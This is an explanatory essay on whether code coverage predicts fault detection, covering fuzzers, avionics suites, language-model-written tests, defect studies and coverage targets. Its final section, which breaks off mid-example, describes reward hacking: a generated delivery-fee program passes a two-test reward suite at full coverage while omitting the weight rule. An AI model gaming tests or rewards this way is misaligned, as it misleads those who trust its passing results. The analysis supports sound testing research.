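A fuzzer that covers more code than another does not always find more bugs. When Böhme and colleagues ranked ten fuzzers by branch coverage and again by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. They also compared fuzzers in pairs, looking at programs where the two differed significantly in both coverage and bug finding. The fuzzer with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on some of those programs, usually 10% to 20% depending on the measures used.

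A fuzzer can run a faulty line without exposing the bug, even though a sanitizer check is itself a branch in the code. Böhme and colleagues explain that the check often fails only after a particular sequence of earlier steps. They still consider coverage an excellent goal for a fuzzer, since bugs are too rare to guide a search.

#### The noise in bug counts

A follow-up four years later, *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), changed the interpretation of that 0.50. Madadi, Lee and colleagues measured how well two bug-based rankings of fuzzers agree with each other. They randomly split the benchmark programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and averaged the agreement over up to 10,000 splits. They used the earlier data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a benchmark whose makers put 138 old bugs back into current programs.

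| Rankings compared, one on each half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs and bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage and bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage rankings were better than bug rankings at predicting which fuzzers would find more bugs in other programs. On Magma, a benchmark designed for comparing fuzzers by bugs, the two rankings did equally well. Much of the disagreement between them in 2022 may therefore have come from noise in the bug counts. A standard correction for such noise divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. It gives 0.89 for Magma and 1.13 for FuzzBench. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the correction is rough, but the results make a large real disagreement unlikely.

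This is stronger support for coverage than the 0.91 was, because it compares fuzzers that ran for the same time. But the fuzzers on Magma form two groups of four, one better than the other, and two measures can rank the groups the same way but order the fuzzers within them differently. Most of the bugs are also the kind that crash a C program. Rankings can also change with the benchmark. Wolff (2022) found in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* that AFL ranks higher on larger programs and when the seeds already cover more code.

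### What happens to coverage when it is the target

In the avionics experiment, Gay and colleagues also directly compared coverage as a target with coverage as a check. Besides using a model checker to generate suites that satisfied MC/DC, they built suites from 1,000 random tests, keeping a test only if it met a new coverage goal. In the four avionics systems, these filtered random suites reached full or nearly full MC/DC. With the output-only oracle, their kill rates were 10 to 23 percentage points higher than those of the model checker's suites. In the vertical flight guidance system, for example, they killed 81.9% of mutants, and the model checker's suites killed 59.3%. Suite size explains little of this gap, because purely random suites of the same two sizes killed 76.6% and 78.2%, respectively.

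So two suites of nearly the same size and coverage can differ widely in the faults they find, depending on how their tests were produced. A random test that happens to meet a coverage goal also does other things, which a test built to meet that goal need not do. Selecting random tests by coverage improved on purely random selection in most of the avionics comparisons, usually by a few percent, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on Defects4J. Gay and colleagues accordingly recommend using coverage to supplement another way of choosing tests.

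Gay points out in *To Call, or Not to Call* that a search-based generator gains coverage quickly by calling one method that calls many others, so people and tools with the same coverage goal write very different tests. A test that covers a method only indirectly may check a result several calls away from it, which gives a wrong value more chances to be masked before the check.

With hand-written tests, coverage may reflect the care of the person who wrote them, but a generator can raise coverage without that care. On the Option class, the EvoSuite users' suites had higher coverage than the other group's but found fewer of the seeded faults. In Gopinath and colleagues' projects, statement coverage correlated less strongly with mutation score for Randoop's suites than for developers' suites. This points in the same direction, but most of Randoop's suites covered very little code, so they are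 hard to compare with the developers' suites.

Fuzzers also pursue coverage, and it has remained more useful there. A fuzzer uses new coverage to choose which inputs to change next, and it may run the same code millions of times with different data instead of stopping after one input per branch. Böhme and colleagues describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which random testing found more than half of the bugs in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

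## Tests written by language models

To get tests from a language model, a developer usually gives it the source code and asks for a suite. The model generates the inputs and expected results together as text, whereas Randoop and EvoSuite run the program and record what it returns. The model's expected results can therefore differ from what the program produces, either because the model got the code's behavior wrong or because it inferred the intended behavior.

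Language models easily achieve high coverage of small programs. In *TESTEVAL*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models to write 20 tests for each of 210 Python programs from LeetCode, a programming exercise site. GPT-4o's tests ran 98.7% of the lines and took 97.2% of the branches, but only 53.0% of the tests had correct assertions. Tests with wrong assertions still count toward coverage because they run the code.

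A wrong assertion fails when the program is correct, which alerts the developer to a problem. But if the program is faulty and the assertion expects the faulty result, the test passes and nobody notices the fault.

### Faulty code in the prompt

Defects4J contains a fault in Commons Lang's method for comparing two texts. Java has several types for storing text, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if their types differ. The faulty version returns false when it compares a plain string with another type. Zhao and colleagues gave the same model each version with the same instructions. The model wrote a test asserting that the two texts are equal when it was given the correct version, and a test asserting that they are not when it was given the faulty one. Both tests run the comparison, but the second passes only while the fault remains.

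Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), using 11 models and 470 programming tasks from three benchmarks. The models received a task description, a program, or both. The faulty programs were the models' own failed attempts at the tasks. A test counted as correct if it passed on the benchmark's own solution, and only correct tests counted towards coverage and fault detection. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks.

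| What the model saw | Correct tests | Line coverage | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 96.8% | 47.4% |
| Description only | 72.4% | 95.5% | 40.6% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 86.5% | 38.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 93.3% | 35.5% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 87.2% | 23.3% |

When the models had no description, giving them faulty code instead of correct code lowered coverage by 6 percentage points but cut fault detection by about a third. Giving them a description along with the faulty code raised fault detection from 23.3% to 38.1% but barely changed the share of correct tests. The models wrote far more correct tests from the description alone than from the description and faulty code together.

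Huang and colleagues also used real faults from two collections of Python projects. Models that saw the corrected code detected 13.5% of the faults, and those that saw the faulty code detected 7.1%. The researchers kept only 41 of the original 993 tasks, those for which the models wrote at least some correct tests, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would find a fault in a typical large project.

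### Comparing suites within and across models

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues used 11 newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, to revisit the 2014 and 2018 experiments that held suite size fixed. Two ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote two suites for each of 318 methods in Defects4J, one from the faulty version and one from the fixed version. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests, or about 12 tests per suite.

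For the suites written from fixed code, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 methods at a time, each with a suite, and calculated the draw's coverage, mutation score and share of real faults detected. They repeated this 1,000 times and looked at the correlations in three ways:

- The pooled view draws from the suites of all 13 settings together.
- The within-model view draws from one setting at a time.
- The across-model view makes no draws. Each setting contributes one data point, which summarises all its suites.

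When results were pooled across models, the number of tests had almost no correlation with mutation score (r = 0.03). Coverage correlated somewhat more strongly with mutation score, but all of its correlations were below 0.4 except one, which was 0.44. Within a single model, the correlations for coverage were mostly below 0.2.

In the earlier experiments, where larger suites killed many more mutants, the researchers set the size of each suite. Here the model decided how many tests each method needed, so a complicated method might get 20 tests and still have more surviving mutants than a simple method with five. The weak correlation with suite size therefore does not mean that extra tests for the same method are useless.

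The within-model correlations need similar care because each setting produced only one suite per method from the fixed code. Two draws from the same setting therefore differ mainly in which methods they contain. The weak correlations mean that the methods a model covers well are often not the ones whose mutants it kills. A developer can't use these correlations to judge which of two suites for the same method is better.

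### Ranking models by coverage

Coverage was much more informative across models. The table gives Pearson correlations, first with all tests and then with a fixed number of randomly chosen tests per method.

| Measures compared across models | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage and mutation score | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Branch coverage and mutation score | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
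| Statement coverage and real faults | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage and real faults | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score and real faults | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Branch coverage predicted real fault detection about as well as mutation score did and consistently better than statement coverage. Fixing the suite size at five or ten tests barely changed how it compared with mutation score. Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with the 2014 advice to use whichever kind of coverage is simplest, and recommend reporting several kinds, including stricter ones. Their data support branch coverage more clearly than stricter criteria, since modified condition coverage correlated with real fault detection at only 0.57, slightly below statement coverage.

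All these figures are based on 13 data points. With so few, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.94. Even that interval is valid only if the points are independent, but two models appear twice and several others share a developer.

The correlations also depend on how the results are averaged across methods. The table gives every method equal weight, whatever its size. If a suite covers all of a 10-statement method and half of a 90-statement one, the average coverage of the two methods is 75%, but the suite covers only 55 of the 100 statements. When Zhao and colleagues used totals instead of per-method averages, the correlation between branch coverage and mutation score fell from 0.82 to 0.25, and with ten tests per method it fell from 0.78 to 0.05. The correlation with real faults fell less, from 0.86 to 0.54.

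Coverage may predict fault detection well across models because both depend on how well a model understands code. A more capable model can work out which inputs reach a difficult branch and what the result should be. If so, coverage helps a developer choose between models, but telling the chosen model to cover more code will not necessarily improve its assertions. The weak correlations within individual models are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

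#### What changes when the code is faulty

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with test suites that the models had written from faulty code, measuring coverage on that code. The correlations between coverage and fault detection were weak on their scale (below 0.4) in all three views. When the input code was correct, the correlation across models had reached 0.86 for branch coverage.

The fee function shows why coverage stops predicting fault detection. Given the condition "weight > 10", a model may write a test for a non-member's 10 kg parcel with an expected fee of 5, which is what the faulty code returns. If the model infers the intended rule instead, the expected fee will be 12. Both tests run the same statements and take the same branches, but only the second detects the fault. Among tests that run the faulty code, detection then depends on whether the model based the expected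 result on the code or on the intended rule, which coverage does not measure.

Mutation score does not solve this problem. A mutation tool needs a suite that passes on the original program, so that any failure is due to the mutant. The test that expects 12 fails on the faulty fee function, so the developer would have to remove it before calculating the score, even though it is the only test that found the fault.

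These results support using coverage to compare models for regression testing, where the current code is correct and the tests must catch later mistakes, but not to judge whether a model has found mistakes in new code. The evidence comes from Java methods in well-known projects, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the developers' tests during training. They doubt that memorization explains much, because the same model wrote substantially different tests for the faulty and fixed versions of a method.

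### When every suite reaches full coverage

Newer models have made coverage even less useful for distinguishing between test suites. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for 100 Python classes. They used four prompts with each of ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 40 combinations produced 100 suites.

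Median line and branch coverage were both 100% in all 40 combinations, while mean mutation scores ranged from 84.3% to 96.2%. Across the individual suites, the correlation with mutation score was 0.11 for line coverage and 0.10 for branch coverage, so each accounted for about 1% of the variation.

Coverage cannot rank test suites that all reach 100%. If the median coverage is 100%, at least half of the suites reach it, so at least a quarter of all pairs are tied. If 90% of the suites reach full coverage, 81% of pairs are tied.

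The low correlation reflects the fact that the tests differed very little in coverage but still differed in fault detection, so it does not show that coverage never matters. A clear shortfall in coverage can still be a useful warning. The combination of model and prompt with the lowest mean line coverage, 89.3%, also had the lowest mean mutation score. It paired Claude Opus, without extended thinking, with a prompt that asked for maintainable tests.

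Suites with more tests had lower mutation scores on average (r = −0.31), but this comparison mixes different models and classes. Larger suites scored slightly higher when Claude Opus was compared with and without extended thinking, using the same prompt and the 52 classes for which both versions produced a working suite. Turning on extended thinking reduced the average number of tests from 56 to 32, and the mutation score fell from 94.3% to 93.2%. The extra tests may have helped a little, but most of them killed no mutant that the smaller suites missed.

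All these figures exclude suites on which the mutation tool could not finish, often because of a wrong import. The number of classes with a usable suite ranged from 7 to 84 out of 100, depending on the combination. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest mean mutation score, 96.2%, but on only seven classes. Al-Ahmad and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the models' scores directly with the 88.3% that human-written suites achieved on 82 classes. They recommend reporting coverage and mutation score together with the number of suites that run.

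### Coverage as a reward for test writers

Developers of test-writing models can also build coverage into training. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write tests. Another model writes many answers to a programming problem, and the answer that passes the most of these tests is chosen.

During training, the model receives a program that the researchers take to be correct and writes a suite for it. The reward depends on what happens when the suite runs:

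| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The suite is not in the required format | −1 |
| The suite crashes | 1 − 2 |
| An assertion fails | 1 − 2 + D |
| Every test passes | 1 + g(c) × (1 + D) |

D is a difficulty score from 0 to 1, calculated from the program's text before any test runs. A harder program brings a larger reward for success and a smaller penalty for a failed assertion. The suite's branch coverage, c, enters through the function

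g(c) = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

where α is a positive constant that sets how sharply the reward rises near full coverage. An earlier version of the reward used c itself. Shi and colleagues found that it led the model to write tests for ordinary inputs and neglect boundary cases. With α = 3, for example, 50% coverage earns 0.18, 75% earns 0.44 and 100% earns 1. The last quarter of the branches is then worth 0.56, compared with 0.25 under the earlier version.

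Training improved the quantities in the reward. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, the share of tests that passed rose from 40.3% to 83.7%, and branch coverage rose from 90.1% to 97.4%. A model trained with the same reward without its exponential term reached only 92.1% branch coverage, so that term accounts for much of the gain in coverage.

The reward does not measure how strong the assertions are. The original two tests pass on the corrected fee function and take every branch, so they earn the highest reward possible for that program. Adding the 10 kg test that would catch the faulty comparison does not increase the reward, and it brings a penalty if the model gets the expected fee wrong. On HumanEval+, another Python benchmark, the model wrote 2.4 assertions per suite after training, down from 4.4. Shi and colleagues interpret the small number as a sign that the model avoids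 redundant checks, but they did not measure whether the missing assertions would have caught any faults.

#### Did the tests find more faults?

Shi and colleagues' closest measure of fault detection is how often the tests select a correct program, since choosing well requires tests that wrong programs fail. They did not report mutation scores or test the model on known faults. The table shows results on HumanEval+, where Llama 3 8B wrote up to 100 candidate programs per problem. Without any selection, its first answer was correct for 53.4% of the problems.

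| Test writer | Tests that pass | Branch coverage | Assertions per suite | Problems solved after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.6B model before training | 34.5% | 73.2% | 4.4 | 55.8% |
| CodeRM, an earlier 8B test writer | 32.8% | 97.0% | 7.2 | 72.1% |
| CVeDRL, 0.6B | 85.9% | 97.5% | 2.4 | 72.1% |

Training made the small model far better at selecting programs, which is evidence that its tests became more useful. This improvement does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the trained model also wrote fewer broken tests and fewer wrong assertions. Shi and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see how coverage and pass rates changed, but did not report how each removal affected program selection.

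In this table, coverage matches the ranking better than the pass rate does. It does less well on MBPP+, where the small model before training and an untrained model with 32 billion parameters had similar branch coverage, at 90.1% and 92.4%. Yet selecting among Llama 3 8B's programs solved 51.0% of the problems with the small model's tests and 65.4% with the larger model's.

Shi and colleagues also justify the reward mathematically. Let p be the probability that an assertion is valid, and let c stand for the probability that a test covers a wrong program's faulty path. They assume that a correct program passes a test with probability p and a wrong one passes with probability 1 − pc. Passing is then evidence that a program is correct if

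p > 1 / (1 + c)

so higher coverage lowers the accuracy that the assertions need. The derivation assumes that a valid assertion always reveals a fault on a path that the test runs. The 12 kg test of the fee function runs the faulty comparison, has a valid assertion and still passes. The formula therefore takes for granted the link between running a fault and detecting it that the experiments on coverage call into question. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests filter out wrong code but have limited ability to establish that a program is correct, and they suggest adding mutation to address this.

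## Coverage in software organisations

Companies test software to reduce the number of faults their customers find. Experiments use mutants and old faults as proxies for that outcome, but researchers can also study it directly by measuring the coverage of real code and counting the defects people later report in it. However, companies do not assign tests to code at random. Heavily tested code differs from lightly tested code in other ways, and those differences can hide the effect of the tests or be mistaken for it.

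### Coverage and reported defects

In *Test coverage and post-verification defects*, Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009) studied Microsoft's Windows Vista and Avaya's reporting system for call centres. Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) report in *Code coverage and postrelease defects* that the raw correlation between coverage and post-release defects in that study was small and negative at Avaya but positive at Microsoft.

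Mockus and colleagues then adjusted for the number of changes developers had made before release, and found that higher coverage was associated with fewer field problems in both products. They also found that code complexity, developers' experience, the type of functionality and the use of remote teams were related to both coverage and quality. Coverage still had an effect after they allowed for these factors, though Kochhar and colleagues describe this effect as very small.

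Kochhar, who had earlier run the Randoop experiment on HTTPClient and Rhino, led the study of open-source software. It covers 100 Java projects that use the bug tracker JIRA and range from 5,000 to about 238,000 lines. For each project, the researchers ran the developers' own tests on a release at least six months old, so users had had time to report bugs. Their coverage figure, which combines line and branch coverage, averaged 38%.

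Across whole projects, coverage had a rank correlation of −0.06 with the number of bugs and 0.16 with the number of bugs per line. Neither is statistically significant, but 100 projects are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The researchers found a significant correlation of −0.36 when they divided coverage by the project's complexity. Dividing by complexity probably produced this correlation, because large projects are complex and have many bugs whatever their coverage. When the researchers used bugs per line instead of the number of bugs, the correlation became positive and was no longer significant.

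The researchers also looked at individual files. The last column of the table comes from their totals for bugs and lines of code.

| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 0.27 |
| 30% to below 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 0.22 |
| 60% to below 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 0.16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 0.14 |

Kochhar and colleagues conclude that coverage and bugs are uncorrelated at the file level, since the rank correlation was only −0.02. Yet files with at least 80% coverage had about half as many bugs per line as files below 30%. Both results are possible because at least 97% of the files had no recorded bug. Files with at least 80% coverage averaged 0.013 bugs each and the rest averaged 0.028, but when bugs are this rare, a gap of that size gives a correlation of only about −0.04.

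Their regression model supports a modest benefit from coverage. With a file's complexity, how often developers had changed it and how many other classes it uses held fixed, each extra percentage point of branch coverage went with 0.3% fewer bugs. The researchers call this very small, but if the effect holds across the whole range, a fully covered file would have about 26% fewer bugs than a similar file with no coverage. Given the standard error, that reduction could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 40%.

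The file-level data are also incomplete because developers did not always name the bug when they recorded its fix. The projects had 2,266 bugs, but the file counts add up to only 841, so the file-level analysis leaves out at least 63% of them.

Gren and Antinyan (2017), in *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, compared only files with 0% or 100% unit test coverage, because the amount of untested code in a half-covered file depends on the file's size. The files came from a product with more than two million lines of code at a large telecommunications equipment company. Its developers used coverage as a guide but had no required percentage. Gren and Antinyan measured coverage at the start and end of a release cycle of about a year and selected 680 files whose coverage had not changed.

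Gren and Antinyan counted every later bug fix in the files they studied. The defects were found by integration tests, system tests and customers using early test releases, so many never reached a finished product. The correlation with defects was −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage, which they translate into 2.9% and 3.6% of the variation in defects. They judged these effects too small to justify the time companies spend on unit testing.

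Coverage can account for a small share of the variation in defects and still correspond to a useful reduction in risk. Suppose half the files have full coverage, and 8% of them contain a defect, compared with 20% of the rest. The fully covered files are 60% less likely to have a defect, but coverage accounts for only 3% of the variation in whether a file has one. Most of the remaining variation is due to chance.

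Gren and Antinyan did not adjust for size, complexity or the number of changes. They held three meetings, each with 10 to 14 software designers, who said that the amount of testing depended mainly on each developer's convictions. Gren and Antinyan therefore assumed that simple and complex files were equally common in both groups of files. Even if they were, developers who believe in testing may differ from other developers in skill or care. Mockus and colleagues had found that developers' experience was related to both coverage and quality.

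### Why well-tested code can have more reported defects

Developers have good reasons to test some code more than other code. They may write more tests for a complicated pricing rule than for a method that returns a customer's name, and they are also more likely to make a mistake in the pricing rule. In the example below, half of the 200 files are complex, and tests reduce the number of defects in both kinds of file.

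| Kind of file | Files with tests | Defects per file with tests | Files without tests | Defects per file without tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 80 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Simple | 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 1 |
| All files | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 1.6 |

Overall, the tested files have more defects than the untested ones because most of the tested files are complex. A researcher who ignored complexity would conclude that tests do harm. The raw correlation between coverage and defects at Microsoft may have been positive for a similar reason, since it reversed when Mockus and colleagues compared code with similar numbers of changes.

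Heavy use has a similar effect. A fault in the checkout page of a busy shop will soon produce a bug report, while the same fault in a yearly export may go unnoticed for a long time. If developers concentrate their tests on the features people use most, the well-tested code will also have the most bug reports. Kochhar and colleagues could adjust for size and complexity but had no measure of how many people used each project or file.

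Their data partly fit the pattern in the example. More complex files tended to have higher branch coverage (rank correlation 0.32) and slightly more bugs (0.10). Branch coverage and bugs had no visible correlation until the regression controlled for complexity and the other factors.

Adjustment can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. When a test exposes a fault before release, the developer's fix adds to the file's number of changes. A study that compares only files with equal numbers of changes may therefore discard some of the benefit of testing, for the same reason that holding suite size constant can. Other differences between files can exaggerate the benefit. Experienced developers may write both better tests and better code, so their files would have fewer defects even without the tests.

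In *The Relation of Test-Related Factors to Software Quality*, Pecorelli, Palomba and De Lucia view the earlier research more favourably, calling coverage and other test-related factors potentially reliable predictors of defects after release. They add that researchers had considered these factors separately, so it is unclear whether each would still predict defects once the others are taken into account.

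### What a required percentage changes

Managers cannot wait for defect reports to judge this month's testing. Beck (2017) observes that the consequences of code quality are either hard to measure or appear long after the quality has changed. A coverage figure is available the same day, but few organisations measured coverage at first. In a 1988 survey by Gelperin and Hetzel, quoted in yegor256's slides *Code Coverage*, 91% of respondents said that their organisation tested systematically at least sometimes, but only 5% measured coverage regularly. By 2014, Groce and colleagues wrote that many companies required some form of coverage.

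Suppose a program has 1,000 statements, of which tests run 700, and the company requires 80% coverage. The developers can reach the target in several ways that add little protection:

| What the developers do | New coverage | What the tests still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run 100 more statements in tests without assertions | 800/1,000 | Wrong results from those statements |
| Test 100 statements that only return stored values | 800/1,000 | Faults in the harder code that had no tests |
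| Exclude 125 unrun statements from the report | 700/875 | Everything the tests missed before |
| Use the report to choose inputs that reach 100 more statements | 800/1,000 | Rules that the code gets wrong or leaves out |

All four fractions equal 80%. An exclusion can be legitimate, for example when a tool generated the code, but the percentage alone does not show whether it is. The tests of stored values may be sound, but they are the easiest way to raise the figure, so a target encourages developers to write them before more useful tests.

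The last row is harder to recognise, because the tests look normal and may have good assertions. Suppose the coverage report for the faulty fee function shows that no test runs the line for heavy parcels. A developer reads the condition "weight > 10", picks 12 kg and expects a fee of 12. The test passes and the line is now covered. A developer who starts from the shop's rule, that parcels of 10 kg or more cost 12, has a reason to try exactly 10 kg, which would reveal the fault. The written rules would also include the forgotten 30 kg limit, which no coverage report can show.

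Brian Marick, a testing consultant, argued against this use of coverage in *How to Misuse Code Coverage* (1999). He warned that coverage numbers are dangerous because they are "objective but incomplete" and too often "distort sensible action". Fowler's *Test Coverage* also quotes his observation that if part of a test suite is weak in a way coverage can detect, it is probably also weak in ways coverage can't detect. An unrun line is therefore a reason to review all the tests for that part of the program. A developer who writes one test just to run the line removes the warning but leaves the other weaknesses in place.

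Groce and colleagues ran a random test generator on two releases of SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, and produced 192 test suites for each release, spending 30 minutes on each suite. The correlation between branch coverage and the number of faults found was 0.31 for one release and 0.36 for the other. But half the suites came from an improved version of the generator that tended to increase both coverage and fault detection. When they analysed the two versions separately, the correlation disappeared in three of the four combinations of release and generator version, and was 0.29 in the fourth.

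Under the Weak Coverage Hypothesis, coverage predicts fault detection when test suites come from different methods or different people, but not necessarily when the suites differ only by chance. Coverage can then be a useful sign of better fault detection even if it doesn't cause it. A team with a better testing process will tend to have both higher coverage and better fault detection, so an outsider can learn something about the process from the coverage figure.

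A target weakens that inference because it gives teams a reason to raise coverage without improving the process. If every team must reach 80%, a careful team and a careless one may both report 81%. Groce and colleagues call writing tests to meet a coverage requirement "testing to the test" and think it is very likely a bad idea, even if coverage and fault detection are well correlated. Where a company or government requires a percentage, they advise testers to aim for a good test suite that also reaches that percentage.

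Developers who write tests before the code cannot base them on a coverage report, because there is no code to measure yet. InfoQ (2009) summarises Microsoft research by Nagappan in which teams that wrote their tests first produced code with 60% to 90% better defect density and took 15% to 35% longer. The same research found that higher coverage did not necessarily mean fewer fixes after release. These findings are consistent with the idea that how developers arrive at their tests matters more than the coverage percentage, but they do not prove it, because the teams may have differed in other ways. Gren and Antinyan suggest that writing tests first may help mainly by making developers understand the code better.

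### Cases, surveys and anecdotes

It is easy to show that developers can meet a coverage target with weak tests, but harder to find out how often they do. Researchers have documented a lot of covered code that tests do not check, including pseudo-tested methods in all 21 projects of one study, but they did not examine whether a coverage target had led developers to write those tests.

Snapshot tests are a documented example of high coverage with much lower fault detection. Fujita and colleagues found a median statement coverage of 86.7% in 249 JavaScript projects that use them alongside other tests. The median mutation score was 36.5%, though it comes from a different selection of the projects. In their survey, 53.3% of developers said ease of implementation was an advantage of snapshot tests. Snapshot tests are therefore a convenient way to meet a coverage requirement, but the survey does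 not show that developers adopt them for that reason.

Gren and Antinyan surveyed companies in Sweden and Brazil as well as a university course. Respondents who reported more unit testing also tended to rate their code's quality higher. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.32 depending on the question, and the lowest was not statistically significant. The survey measured how often people wrote and ran unit tests, but not why, and it measured opinions about quality rather than defects.

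The evidence on why developers write weak tests is anecdotal. One of the top developers at a company in that survey feared that some colleagues wrote unit tests to feel they had done everything necessary, rather than to ensure quality. Cognitect's *How To Fail With 100% Test Coverage* draws on a consultancy's work bringing dozens of projects to full coverage. It calls full coverage meaningless without other good habits and lists what can still go wrong, including tests that specify too little or too much.

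InfoQ's *Code Coverage Stats Misleading* describes how John Casey, a developer of the build tool Maven, used coverage reports to track his progress while restructuring one of its plugins. He wrote a new suite of small tests and reached nearly perfect coverage of the parts he considered critical, but came to see the figures as misleading. These accounts come from people with direct experience and make the problem believable, but they do not show what share of teams respond to a target in this way or how many extra defects result.

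### Coverage as a map of untested code

The argument for measuring coverage is stronger when coverage is low. A test cannot detect a fault in a line it never runs, but running a line does not guarantee that the test checks it. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (2019) describes covered code as code that "(probably) is" tested and uncovered code as code that "(definitely) is not". The post on Google's testing blog that gave the recoverable-error example calls high coverage necessary but not sufficient for well-tested code.

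The certainty applies only to the tests that the coverage tool observed. At the telecommunications company, a file with 0% unit test coverage still went through integration and system tests. An unrun line may also be unreachable by any input, or the developers may have decided not to test it.

Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), testing specialists at Google, defend coverage on practical grounds. They write that they have spent several decades running testing initiatives at very large software companies and have consistently advocated using coverage data to assess risk and find gaps in testing. They also call coverage a surprisingly polarising subject and say that discussions of it tend to become endless arguments between fixed camps. Their case is a professional judgement about what developers can do with coverage data, which correlations between coverage and defects do not measure.

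Groce and colleagues are more cautious about using coverage even to find gaps in a test suite. This use assumes that testing the unrun code would often have caught a fault that escaped, and they say that nobody really knows how often this is true. They discuss two well-known security faults to show that such tests may or may not catch a fault.

Apple's iOS once had a bug in the code it used to set up secure connections. A programmer had accidentally repeated a line that jumps to the end of a function. The extra jump skipped the step that verifies a server's key, and the function could then report success. No input could reach the verification step, so any coverage report would have marked it as unrun. Developers might still have ignored the gap because the case was awkward to test. A compiler warning about unreachable code could also have exposed the mistake.

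The other was Heartbleed, a fault in the OpenSSL encryption library. The program copied as many bytes as a network message specified, without checking that the message contained that many. An attacker could specify too many and receive whatever lay next in memory, including passwords and keys. The program runs the same lines for normal and malicious messages, so a test suite could cover all of that code without revealing the fault. Groce and colleagues doubt that ordinary mutation testing would have revealed it either.

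Some broader evidence suggests that having no coverage at all is a warning sign. Kochhar and colleagues describe a study by Ahmed and colleagues of many systems from GitHub and Apache. Coverage had only a weak negative correlation with the number of later bug fixes, but parts of a program run by at least one test had half as many bug fixes as parts run by none. Developers do not choose at random what to test, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

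#### Where to stop

A team also has to decide when to stop closing coverage gaps. Mockus and colleagues found that test effort grows exponentially with coverage, while the reduction in field problems grows only linearly (also recorded in slides from Colorado State University, 2020). Suppose effort doubles with every ten percentage points. Going from 80% to 90% would then take about as much work as reaching 80%, but would prevent no more field problems than going from 10% to 20% did. At some point, the team would prevent more defects by spending those hours on code review or system tests.

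That point depends on how serious a failure would be, so one percentage is unlikely to suit every program. A team can also measure whether its own coverage work justifies the effort. To do this, Manu, Nagpal and colleagues at Microsoft raised the block coverage of a .NET Framework 4 component from 91% to 100%. They recorded the time spent and the number and importance of the problems found, then compared the results with those of other testing activities.

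Several practitioners would keep coverage reports but not use them to judge teams. Fowler thinks the reports are of little value to management, because it takes technical knowledge to tell whether the tests are good or whether an uncovered line matters. *Use Coverage as a Tool, not a Target* recommends that developers run the report while they are writing the code and its tests, and look for gaps that surprise them. Shore, in *Don’t Measure Unit Test Code Coverage*, would drop the measure for teams that write tests first. He advises them to find out why defects escaped and change the design or process to prevent that kind of defect. This approach starts from the outcome the company cares about, but it depends on some defects escaping. For teams that cannot take that risk, he suggests having experienced testers explore the program and analysing the defects they find.

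#### Coverage gates and tests written by models

Some teams use a coverage gate, an automatic check that rejects a code change if coverage is too low. Language models make such a gate much easier to pass. In the experiment by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, at least half of the suites from every combination of model and prompt reached full coverage. Those suites would have passed any coverage gate, regardless of their mutation scores. The experiment used single classes, so it does not show how gates affect defects in a company's code.

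A gate also cannot detect whether a model based a test's expected results on the requirements or on the code. If a model is given the faulty fee function and writes a test that expects the wrong fee, the test passes, coverage rises and the gate accepts the change.

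## Coverage of the reference solution and the behaviour of generated programs

Whoever builds a reward suite usually measures its coverage on the reference solution, the program known or assumed to be correct, because the programs it will score don't exist yet. During training, the suite scores thousands of generated programs, which may have different branches from the reference solution, use another method or leave out part of the task. The coverage figure therefore describes a different program from the ones being scored, whereas a company's coverage report describes the same program that its tests protect.

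### Programs that pass the same two tests

Take the corrected fee function as the reference solution and the original two tests as the reward suite. A 12 kg parcel for a non-member must cost 12, and a 3 kg parcel for a member must cost nothing. The suite has full statement and branch coverage of the reference. The model in training might write this:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, member):
    if member:
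        return 0
    return 12
```

This program passes both tests and earns the full reward. The tests also run all three of its statements and take both of its branches, so coverage of the generated program is 100% as well. But the program charges a non-member 12 instead of 5 for a 3 kg parcel because it has no weight rule. This is a fault of omission, and missing code adds nothing to the denominator of the coverage fraction.

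Another generated program might follow the reference but add a surcharge that the task never mentioned:

```
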